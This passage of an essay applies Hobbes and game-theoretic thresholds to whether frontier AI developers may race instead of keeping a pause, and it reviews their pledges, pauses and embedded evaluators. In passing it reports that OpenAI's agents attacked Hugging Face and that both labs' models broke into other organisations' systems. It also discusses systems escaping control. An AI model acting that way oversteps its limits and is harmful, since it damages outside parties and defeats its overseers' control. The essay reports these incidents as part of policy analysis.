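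That comfort might not last if AI became powerful enough to disable another country's defences in a day, or if a system that escaped control in one country also did damage in another. States would then be nearly as vulnerable as individuals. But the greater danger would also give them a stronger reason to seek an agreement. And unlike a private person in the state of nature, each state has subjects, and can make its own developers keep any agreement it accepts.

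An American developer that fears a Chinese one is therefore subject to a government in the position of a gladiator, and is not quite in that position itself. Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to judge what peace and defence require, so whether America can safely accept a slower pace is for the government to decide. Bessent said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A developer can quote him in its favour, but it is then arguing that it does what its government wants, and it would have to slow down if the government changed its mind.

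### Whether a company has a right of nature

Even with no government above it, a company might not have the right of nature, which Hobbes's argument depends on. That right is a liberty to preserve one's own life, and a company has no life in the ordinary sense. If Alder loses its customers and closes, its engineers are still alive, and most of them find other jobs.

The best case for Alder begins with chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes calls cities and kingdoms "but greater families" and says they justly enlarge their territory for their own security because they have no other protection. Kingdoms are artificial bodies, as companies are, and Hobbes still allows them to arm and strike first, so it is not obvious why Alder cannot also act on the right of nature.

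One answer is that a kingdom protects its people's lives. Its subjects have handed over their own defence and may die if it falls. Alder's staff and shareholders have not handed their defence to Alder and still rely on the police. Hobbes also says that merchants' companies exist for the "particular gain of every adventurer", meaning everyone who has put money in. A company that fears for its market share is moved mainly by competition for gain, one of his three causes of quarrel. The argument for striking first depended on another, distrust, among people who feared for their lives.

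Hobbes gives a second answer in Chapter 22. A body of this sort exists within a state, and its powers reach only as far as its charter and the law allow. If it commits a crime, the state can dissolve it, which Hobbes says is a capital punishment for "artificial and fictitious bodies". He says that a man condemned to death may lawfully resist, but he never suggests that a company may resist being dissolved.

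A developer could reply that the lives at stake are those of its staff and of everyone else. Suppose Alder's founders sincerely believe that Birch will soon build a system that kills people, and that only a safer system built by Alder could prevent this. On Hobbes's view, the founders have a right to defend themselves because they are human beings, and they could not give it up by joining a company. But the right covers only what they sincerely think is necessary to survive, which would not include keeping a lead in office software sales. They would also have to believe that building their own system made them safer, which is hard to believe if Birch is hurrying because Alder is racing it.

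### Whether subjects who could ask for a rule can plead the state of nature

In chapter 27, Hobbes discusses subjects who break the law out of fear. If a man attacks me and I can save my life only by wounding him, I commit no crime even if he dies, because the law cannot protect me in time. But if I kill him because his threats make me think he will kill me when he can, I commit a crime, since I had the time and means to ask the sovereign for protection. Hobbes adds that only the fear of bodily harm can excuse breaking the law. So subjects no longer have the right to strike first, which he gave to everybody in the state of nature.

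The case against the developers is that they have had years to ask for protection from one another. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI, told Axios that the companies had spent those years stalling any broad regulation. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said, and he argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, the developers obstructed regulation that might have protected them from one another, and are now racing because they lack that protection.

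The developers' request for an antitrust exemption does not fully answer this. An exemption would let them make an agreement that any of them might break, whereas a rule would bind all of them, including those that would rather not agree. A developer that has asked only for an exemption has not yet asked its sovereign for protection in Hobbes's sense.

Hobbes also mentions countries where great families fought private wars with one another. He says it is evident that they acted unjustly "or else that they had no Commonwealth". Developers would find it hard to claim that they have no commonwealth when they register patents, enforce contracts and report break-ins to the police.

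Much can also be said for the view that frontier developers are in a state of nature. Fortune reports that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that would verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise describes laboratories that cannot slow down alone. The government responded with an accord that nobody can enforce and an interagency Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced the force on 4 October, and it was to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. A statute might take years, while Birch could finish a training run in months. Hobbes excuses people whom the law cannot reach in time, as well as those whose government is too weak to protect them.

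These points are strongest for a developer that has publicly asked for a binding rule, has not privately lobbied against one, and has had no protection from the government. But they do not put even that developer in the state of nature. A sovereign that turns down a request is still the sovereign. Hobbes leaves it to the sovereign to decide what safety requires, and a subject who thinks the decision foolish must still live under it. The exception for emergencies does not help much either, because it covers a person with no other way to escape death. A developer that faces a loss of business, or a danger that may come in two years, has other options.

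So the fourth step of the argument is false as it stands for developers under one government. The American state could pass a law compelling them to hold back, and the European Union can already take a model off its own market. The developers can still truthfully say that, in the United States, the rules described here do not require rivals to train more slowly. This weaker claim matters to the rest of the argument because Hobbes exempts people from acting on the laws of nature when they lack enough security, and a government that could restrain Birch gives Alder very little security until it does.

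Alder therefore cannot claim the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever it judges necessary. It is free to go on training because no law forbids it, which is the ordinary liberty of a subject. If Congress limited the size of training runs, Alder would be obliged to comply, whereas a company in the state of nature could still decide for itself whether to do so.

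## How much suspicion is enough

Without a law that restrains Birch, Alder has to judge for itself whether it is secure enough to hold back. Hobbes requires a suspicion to be reasonable, but he never says how likely the breach has to be. A developer has some doubt about its rival whether it puts the chance of a breach at 1 per cent or 99 per cent. The probability at which suspicion becomes reasonable depends on how much a developer would lose by trusting a rival that races, and how much it would lose by racing against a rival that would have held back.

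### The threshold

Suppose Alder and Birch must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back for six months. Alder values mutual restraint at R, racing while Birch holds back at T, mutual racing at P, and holding back while Birch races at S. Let *p* be the chance that Birch races whatever Alder does.

If Alder holds back, it can expect (1 − *p*)R + *p*S. If it races, it can expect (1 − *p*)T + *p*P. Holding back is at least as good when

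(1 − *p*)(R − T) ≥ *p*(P − S).

R − T is what Alder throws away if it races against a company that would have held back. P − S is what it saves by racing if Birch was going to race anyway. When both are positive, the condition becomes

*p* ≤ (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the most suspicion Alder can have and still do better by holding back.

| R | T | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
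| 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | −10 | 20% |
| 10 | 7 | −9 | −10 | 75% |

With the first set of values, Alder would lose 3 by racing if Birch held back and save 2 by racing if Birch raced, so it should hold back unless it thinks Birch is more than 60 per cent likely to race. If being overtaken would be a disaster, valued at −10, racing could save Alder 12 and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. In the last row, being overtaken is just as bad, but racing together is nearly as bad. Racing then saves Alder only 1, so it should hold back even if it thinks Birch will probably race.

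The formula assumes that Birch's choice does not depend on Alder's. But Birch might intend to hold back, then notice Alder racing and join in, which makes racing worth less to Alder than T. With the first set of values and an even chance that Birch would join in, T falls from 7 to 4.5, halfway to P, and the threshold rises from 60 to 73 per cent. A developer whose rivals watch it closely therefore has less to gain from racing than one that can keep a large training run secret.

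### When suspicion makes no difference

If racing together is no better than being overtaken, P − S is zero or less. As long as Alder also prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, no amount of suspicion can release it from its obligation. Even if Alder knew that Birch was racing, it would gain nothing by joining in.

At the other extreme, racing may be the better choice whatever Birch does. If R and T are equal and P is greater than S, the threshold is zero, so the slightest suspicion is enough. If T is greater than R, Alder should race even when certain that Birch will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a developer in it cannot truthfully say it races out of fear, because it would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

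In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a thesis applying Hobbes to learning machines, Long (2019) compares the assurance game, or stag hunt, with the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer together or a hare alone, and a hunter leaves his post only because he fears that the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma, greed also gives him a reason to leave. In Long's stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 if both stay, 3 if only he leaves, 1 if both leave and 0 if only he stays. These payoffs put the threshold for leaving at a 50 per cent chance that the other hunter will leave. Swapping the 4 and the 3 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, so a small change in what a company gains by cheating can decide whether trust matters at all.

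Suspicion can also be a reason for restraint. Suppose Alder would like to race alone but thinks that both companies racing would be worse than being overtaken. Then the surer it is that Birch will race, the more reason it has to hold back. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

### More than one rival

Most developers have several rivals. If Alder has four, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of racing, the chance that at least one races is 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). With a threshold of 20 per cent, Alder could trust any one of them but not all four. To trust all four, it would need to put each rival's chance of racing at about 5 per cent.

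Alder should check two things before using the 34 per cent figure. The first is whether its rivals' decisions are independent. If all four would race for the same reason, such as news of a technical breakthrough, they will tend to race together or not at all, and the chance that at least one races is closer to 10 per cent. The second is which rival is most likely to race, because the value of S depends on who races. If it is the weakest of the four, Alder should not combine that company's chance of racing with the damage that the strongest could do.

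### Which losses count

A developer could justify racing on almost any suspicion by assigning a low enough value to S, the payoff from holding back while a rival races. Hobbes limits which losses can count toward S, because he exempts people from an obligation when keeping it would ruin them, not when it would only reduce their profit.

In the second row of the table, racing would save Alder 12 points if Birch raced. Suppose that 10 of those points come from lost sales and a lower share price, and only 2 from the danger of ruin. If Alder leaves out those 10, the threshold rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Alder should examine T in the same way. If 2 of its 7 points come from taking customers while Birch holds back, Alder cannot count them as necessary for its safety. Without them, T is 5 and the threshold is 71 per cent.

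The calculation is very different for a person in Hobbes's natural condition, because S is death. If S is −1,000 and the other values are as before, the threshold is 0.3 per cent, and a man who has almost no reason to suspect his neighbour should still attack him. Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian game theory, which studies players who are unsure what kind of person they face. He finds that universal conflict can break out even when most people would strictly prefer peace, and that the value people put on their own lives is one of its main causes.

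A company has no life to lose in this sense, so this part of the argument does not apply to it directly. If its founders fear that a rival's system might kill them, they also have to ask whether their own might, and that risk affects P and T as well as S.

### When the race endangers the racer

Racing could harm Alder in two ways, which raise the threshold by different amounts. In the first row of the table, the threshold is 60 per cent. If racing adds an expected loss of 1 for whoever races, for example because a hurried model damages only its maker, T falls to 6 and P to 1, and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If everybody bears that loss as soon as anyone races, S also falls, to −1, and the threshold rises only to 67 per cent, because Alder cannot avoid the shared danger by holding back if Birch races.

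Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous to both countries. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They borrow two assumptions from people who favour racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should be afraid to race.

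If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The state building it could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, could not see how far the project had got, or thought they were likely to win. If they did not understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. They would be unlikely to miss the project's progress, because it would need enormous data centres. If they thought they were likely to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. A system able to defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would threaten democracy at home.

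Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. They illustrate it with values of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for being overtaken (their table matches their description only if the column player's payoff is listed first). With these values, which are not estimates, racing has the higher expected payoff only if the rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. In another example, a state about to build superintelligence sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the state stops. The state regards these outcomes as equally bad, so racing can still be the rational choice.

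Only part of this argument applies to companies. A laboratory in California need not expect a rival laboratory to bomb it, although a foreign government might. The danger of losing control does apply, because an escaped system would threaten its developer's staff as much as anyone else.

### How much the shared danger raises the threshold

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, study when such a danger would be great enough. They imagine two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to develop artificial general intelligence, which could replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks, receives *A*, and the other receives the smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one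 accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

Accelerating therefore gains a country *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), whichever pace the other chooses. If *g* is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, restraint by both is stable, and the formula for the threshold reduces to

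1 − *g*/*c*.

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a 25 per cent chance of winning. Then *g* is 2. If the shared danger amounts to a loss of 2.5, each country can tolerate a 20 per cent suspicion that the other will accelerate. If it amounts to a loss of 10, each can tolerate 80 per cent. So restraint is possible in principle when the danger exceeds the advantage, but if the margin is very small, a small doubt will end it.

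*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates the same difficulty. In its model, winning the race is as good as losing it is bad, and the winner may lose control of its system, a catastrophe for both sides. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of losing control passes 10 per cent. An agreement then becomes feasible in the game theorist's sense. But at 10 per cent the tolerable suspicion is still zero. With the chance of losing control held at 10 per cent, the tolerable suspicion rises to 50 per cent if the catastrophe is eighteen times as bad as victory is good, and to 91 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

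Both models assume that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first creates. Abraham and colleagues list this among their model's limitations. If a second racer did add danger, P would fall and S would not. With *g* = 2 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the second racer adds a further cost of 1 to both sides, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and if it adds 2, no level of suspicion justifies joining the race. It therefore matters whether a second careless developer adds much danger. It probably does if the two developers' systems could fail separately, or if each company would respond to the other by cutting more tests.

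Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race whose danger depends on who wins. A state that pauses builds superintelligence safely if it gets there first, while a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore replaces a possible safe victory with a risky one. They measure the harm of catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, which they set at 1. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's equations, each should race whatever the other does if the harm is below about 1.6, and pause whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. In between, each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. It should race if it puts that likelihood above about 21 per cent when the harm is 2, or above about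 80 per cent when the harm is 5.

When one state has a clear lead, a fourth result is possible, which the paper calls subversion. The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the state behind it races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. More suspicion would not change the leader's mind, so a developer far ahead of its rivals may have good reason to hold back even when it is almost sure that they won't.

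Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, which they warn are very uncertain. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single choice between two players, and expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium. They suggest that governments have come to see the danger as greater, citing public statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023, though a government may found a safety institute and still put winning the race first.

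Critics think these models underestimate how much the winner would gain. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, thinks any agreement would be very unstable because breaking out is so easy and the reward so great. Hunter Ash, also quoted there, argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but once a rival has switched on a working superintelligence it is too late to retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

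In terms of these models, Aschenbrenner and Ash claim that *g* is very large. They may be right, in which case the threshold is low or zero. But Ash's 50 per cent is the right figure only if doom is no worse than victory is good. Someone who thinks doom is much worse can favour restraint at far lower odds. A reader of the post makes the opposite objection, that victory could be better than doom is bad, especially for a person who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age. The people deciding for a company may feel this temptation, which Hobbes would not count as fear.

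*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) is a more direct comparison for companies. It models development teams that can follow or ignore safety precautions. Teams that ignore them work faster but may lose all their gains in a disaster. If ignoring precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast in a short race, and the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, yet carelessness tends to spread. At 75 per cent, a team still does better to be careful if the other team is, but only if it thinks the chance that the other is careless is no more than 40 per cent. When the winner takes everything, even a severe risk to a team's own gains does not reliably make it careful.

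### How suspicion feeds itself

So far *p* has been a fixed number. But Birch is also deciding how far to trust Alder, and its decision depends partly on how far it thinks Alder trusts it. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder thinks that *he* is about to. Schelling asked whether a small temptation to strike first could grow in this way until both sides attacked.

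A small suspicion can be enough to start a race, depending on how nervous the developers are. Suppose each developer thinks a rival has a 10 per cent chance of being the kind that races no matter what. Developers not of that kind hold back until the chance that a rival will race exceeds their own threshold. Nobody knows anyone else's threshold, but everyone knows the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent.

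Every developer begins by expecting a 10 per cent chance that another will race. One-fifth of the conditional developers have thresholds below that, so they will race too, which adds 18 points and brings the total to 28 per cent. More than half of the conditional developers have thresholds below 28 per cent, which raises the total to about 60. That is above everybody's threshold, so all of them will race. They reach this decision before anyone has acted, just by working out what the others will conclude, although nine-tenths of them would have held back if they could have relied on the rest.

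Now suppose the thresholds are spread evenly from 20 to 100 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of racing is too low to change anyone's decision, so it stays at 10. Even if a false rumour raised everyone's estimate to 50 per cent, only 44 per cent would race. If everyone then lowered their estimate to 44, only 37 per cent would race, and further revisions would bring the figure down to 29, 20 and finally 10.

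Reducing the number of companies that race regardless would help less than raising the lowest thresholds. If such companies made up 1 per cent of the nervous group instead of 10, the figures would be 1, 3, 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100, so the same race would follow after a few more steps. To raise the lowest thresholds, the parties to a pause could, for instance, promise that if one of them cheated, the others would share their research with any company that had fallen behind by keeping its word. That would make S less bad for the most nervous company, which would then need more evidence before it raced.

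Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two players who decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither does, but would arm if he expected the other to. There is a small probability that a player will arm whatever the other does. Baliga and Sjöström identify conditions under which this small probability makes an arms race certain. They also find that if such players are rare enough, talking beforehand can make a race very unlikely.

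These models are closer to Hobbes than a simple assurance game is. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, point out that the simple game doesn't prove that war must break out, because it also allows everyone to stay at peace. The prisoner's dilemma does predict war, but it leaves out the people who, in Hobbes's words, "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". Schaefer and Sohn want a model in which many kinds of people are unsure about one another, and war results even if hardly anyone enjoys conquest. In their model, people care how much they have compared with others, and uncertainty about how much others care about this destroys trust step by step.

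The two sets of thresholds suggest that the unravelling happens in some groups and not in others, whereas Hobbes wanted to show that it happens whenever there is no common power. A developer therefore cannot cite the logic of the situation as proof that its rivals will race. It needs some reason to think that they are as nervous as the first group. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rational states could trust one another once each had shown that it was rational. The first group is a difficulty for that suggestion, because everyone in it who raced from fear was reasoning correctly.

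### Attacking with nothing to gain

Fear can give people a reason to attack even when nobody can profit from attacking. Suppose two strangers each have $20 and a button. The first to press loses $1, but the other loses $10 and can no longer press. If neither presses within a minute, both keep all their money. Each has a financial reason to press only if he thinks the other is going to.

Even a fairly trusting person might press. He gets $20 if both wait, $19 if only he presses, and $10 if only the other presses. If both mean to press, each will be first about half the time, so he gets $14.50 on average. Pressing therefore loses him $1 if the other waits and gains him $4.50 if the other means to press. It is the better choice if he thinks the chance that the other means to press is above 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 18 per cent. If the slower player lost only $3 instead of $10, that threshold would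 be 50 per cent.

The two players might talk first. Baliga and Sjöström show that talking can help in an arms race, but a bare promise to wait is weak evidence that a player will wait. A player who means to press does better if the other waits, so he will make the same promise. Birch has the same reason to lie if it means to race. Alder needs to ask for something that a company planning to race would find harder to give than a promise.

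### Asking for assurance first

Hobbes describes nothing between a binding covenant and one voided by reasonable suspicion, but American commercial law provides an intermediate stage. Under Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on which US states base their rules about the sale of goods, a buyer or seller with reasonable grounds for insecurity about the other's performance may make a written demand for adequate assurance. Until the assurance arrives, the worried party may suspend its own performance where commercially reasonable, except for anything it has already received payment for. If the other side gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time, which may not exceed thirty days, it has repudiated the contract, and the worried party may treat the contract as broken.

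Suppose a bakery has ordered flour for December and hears in November that the mill has stopped supplying other customers. The bakery can ask the mill for proof that the flour is in store and withhold payment while it waits, rather than paying in advance or cancelling. This rule covers sales of goods, so it does not apply to a promise to pause AI training, but developers could write something similar into an agreement.

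Suppose Alder's threshold is 20 per cent, and a leaked document makes it think Birch is 30 per cent likely to break their pause. Alder should race if it follows the formula alone. Instead, it asks Birch to let an auditor see how Birch is using its largest group of chips. Alder thinks Birch would be 90 per cent likely to agree if it meant to keep the pause, but only 20 per cent likely if it meant to race. If Birch agrees, the chance that it will race falls to about 9 per cent, and Alder should hold back. If Birch refuses, the chance rises to about 77 per cent. Either answer gives Alder a much better basis for its decision than the leak did.

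If Alder had asked only for a public statement, which it thought a racing Birch was as likely to make as an honest one, the answer would have left the chance at 30 per cent. But Alder should not ask for too much either. Katzke and Futerman discuss research on why arms control is rare, which finds that inspections open enough to prove compliance often reveal secrets, which weakens the country inspected. If Alder demanded Birch's training methods, an honest Birch might well refuse, and Alder would learn very little from the refusal. Records of how much computing power Birch used in a given month would reveal fewer secrets and be better evidence of whether it was racing.

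A developer could therefore respond in proportion to its suspicion. While the chance of a breach is clearly below its threshold, it keeps its promise and asks ordinary questions. When something new raises the chance near or above the threshold, it demands a specific assurance by a set date. Until then, it may suspend the parts of its restraint that it can later resume, for instance by preparing a training run without starting it. It returns to full restraint if the assurance arrives, but may treat the agreement as broken if the date passes without a good answer.

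Suspension carries a risk, because Birch may take Alder's preparations as proof that Alder is about to race. Alder can reduce this risk by telling Birch what it is preparing, why, and what answer would make it stop. It should also offer the same inspection it demands, since Birch now has grounds for insecurity too. The parties would also do well to name someone in advance to judge whether a demand is reasonable and an answer adequate. A court does this for the bakery and the mill, but without such a judge, two developers could each declare the other's assurance inadequate and start to race.

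Waiting is sometimes too dangerous. If Birch could gain a decisive lead within a week, Hobbes would not require Alder to wait thirty days for an answer that could come only after its ruin. But most training runs take months. If a developer could spend two weeks finding out whether its fear is justified, at little risk to itself, and instead races at once, it has not shown that it was afraid.

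## What developers know about one another's conduct

The fifth step of the argument was that developers have reason to suspect that their rivals will not hold back. The suspicion could be that rivals will keep going while nobody has agreed to stop, or that they would break an agreement to slow down if they made one.

Rival developers plainly will not stop on their own. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists products that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched in early October 2026, less than a month after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace. But only the suspicion that a rival would break an agreement to stop could void a covenant, and the launches are poor evidence for that, because a company that will not stop alone may be glad to stop if others do. The launches broke no promise either, since Amodei had not asked anyone to stop releasing models.

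Several kinds of evidence bear on the second suspicion. Some acts show that a company means to keep its word, and others show that it does not. Some incidents suggest that a company could not keep its word even if it tried. Other facts were known to everyone before the promises of 2026, so under Hobbes's rule about new causes of fear, they cannot void a later agreement.

### The record before 2026

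In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies against a detailed rubric. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60 per cent.

These scores are hard to interpret. The commitments were often vague, and nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain from public information what the companies had done, so a company that kept a promise quietly could score worse than one that kept it in public. OpenAI's score also doesn't mean that it is 83 per cent likely to keep its next promise. None of the commitments required a company to hold back a model while a rival went ahead, which would be much more expensive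 than publishing a report.

OpenAI made an expensive promise when it pledged at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, one of its former safety researchers, said that it had not kept the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman then reaffirmed the pledge. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept it, because they could not see how the company used its computers.

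They knew even less about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When it released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying document did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concedes that the company might have run tests without publishing the results, but adds that not disclosing them strengthens the case for American companies that also want to cut corners. A developer that reasons this way treats a lack of evidence as evidence of bad conduct.

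A rival has also taken up work that another company refused on principle. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Defense Department cut off Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses. Developers can see from this that if they hold back without an agreement, a rival may take the work. OpenAI did not breach faith, since it had not promised Anthropic that it would refuse such work.

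### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Holland & Knight report that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

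Neither company made its pause depend on a rival's conduct. Both had found their own models breaking into other organisations' systems, so the pauses show that a developer may stop when its own models alarm it. It might behave differently if its models seemed safe and only an agreement required it to stop.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for collective action but bound no company. It is still useful evidence about attitudes, because the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. Comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show that they did not all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic in a crisis.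 John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred that the laboratories design the tools themselves before the government stepped in.

The September promises to admit embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access) were unconditional. Amodei made his promise first, and Altman made his in response. The rest of Amodei's proposal depended on others, since common limits on the pace of progress required other companies and some help from government, and an international limit required other countries.

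The first move that involved the largest sacrifice came in November, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had forced the delay, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it.

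A rival might wonder whether the delay set Anthropic back at all. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, somebody inside would reveal it. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic is lying, but a weaker one to the charge that the delay was convenient, because if the company had little to pretrain in November, its staff could truthfully say that pretraining had stopped.

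Other changes are harder to explain as convenience. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others. But it continued smaller research projects, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests that legislation require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint he would accept if his rivals had to accept it too.

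On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a movable limit on how far an AI system may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that it had protected itself against the risks of one level before moving to the next. They want the whole industry to agree on safety guidelines, because otherwise a careful company would lose to careless ones. UA.News notes that they do not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal shows that OpenAI is willing to discuss terms, but it gives rivals nothing to rely on yet.

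Some smaller companies have said they do not want an agreement. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most money and computing power. A developer can expect such companies to stay outside a pact, but it cannot accuse them of bad faith or infer from their absence that the larger companies would cheat.

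### Whether the evaluators are in place

By December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in evaluators, on very different terms.

Anthropic's first choice of assessor was the consulting firm Accenture, which was not obviously independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the assessment directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

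According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic later gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its assessments, but it may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. Only METR has these terms so far. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's permission to publish.

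On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

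The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of assessors' teams and chooses which OpenAI employees they may speak to. METR's first alignment assessment covers a single training run. Transluce has six weeks and is not allowed to tell the public what it learns about models OpenAI uses only internally. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was the first job Amodei had given to embedded evaluators, and it is the one a rival most needs done.

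OpenAI has an innocent explanation for some of these limits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic worried that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, and had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Each company disputed parts of that account. But Anthropic had the same worry and eventually gave METR wider access, so the need for secrecy does not fully explain why OpenAI gave less.

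OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but evaluators will learn less if other employees become afraid to talk to them, whatever the evaluators' contracts allow.

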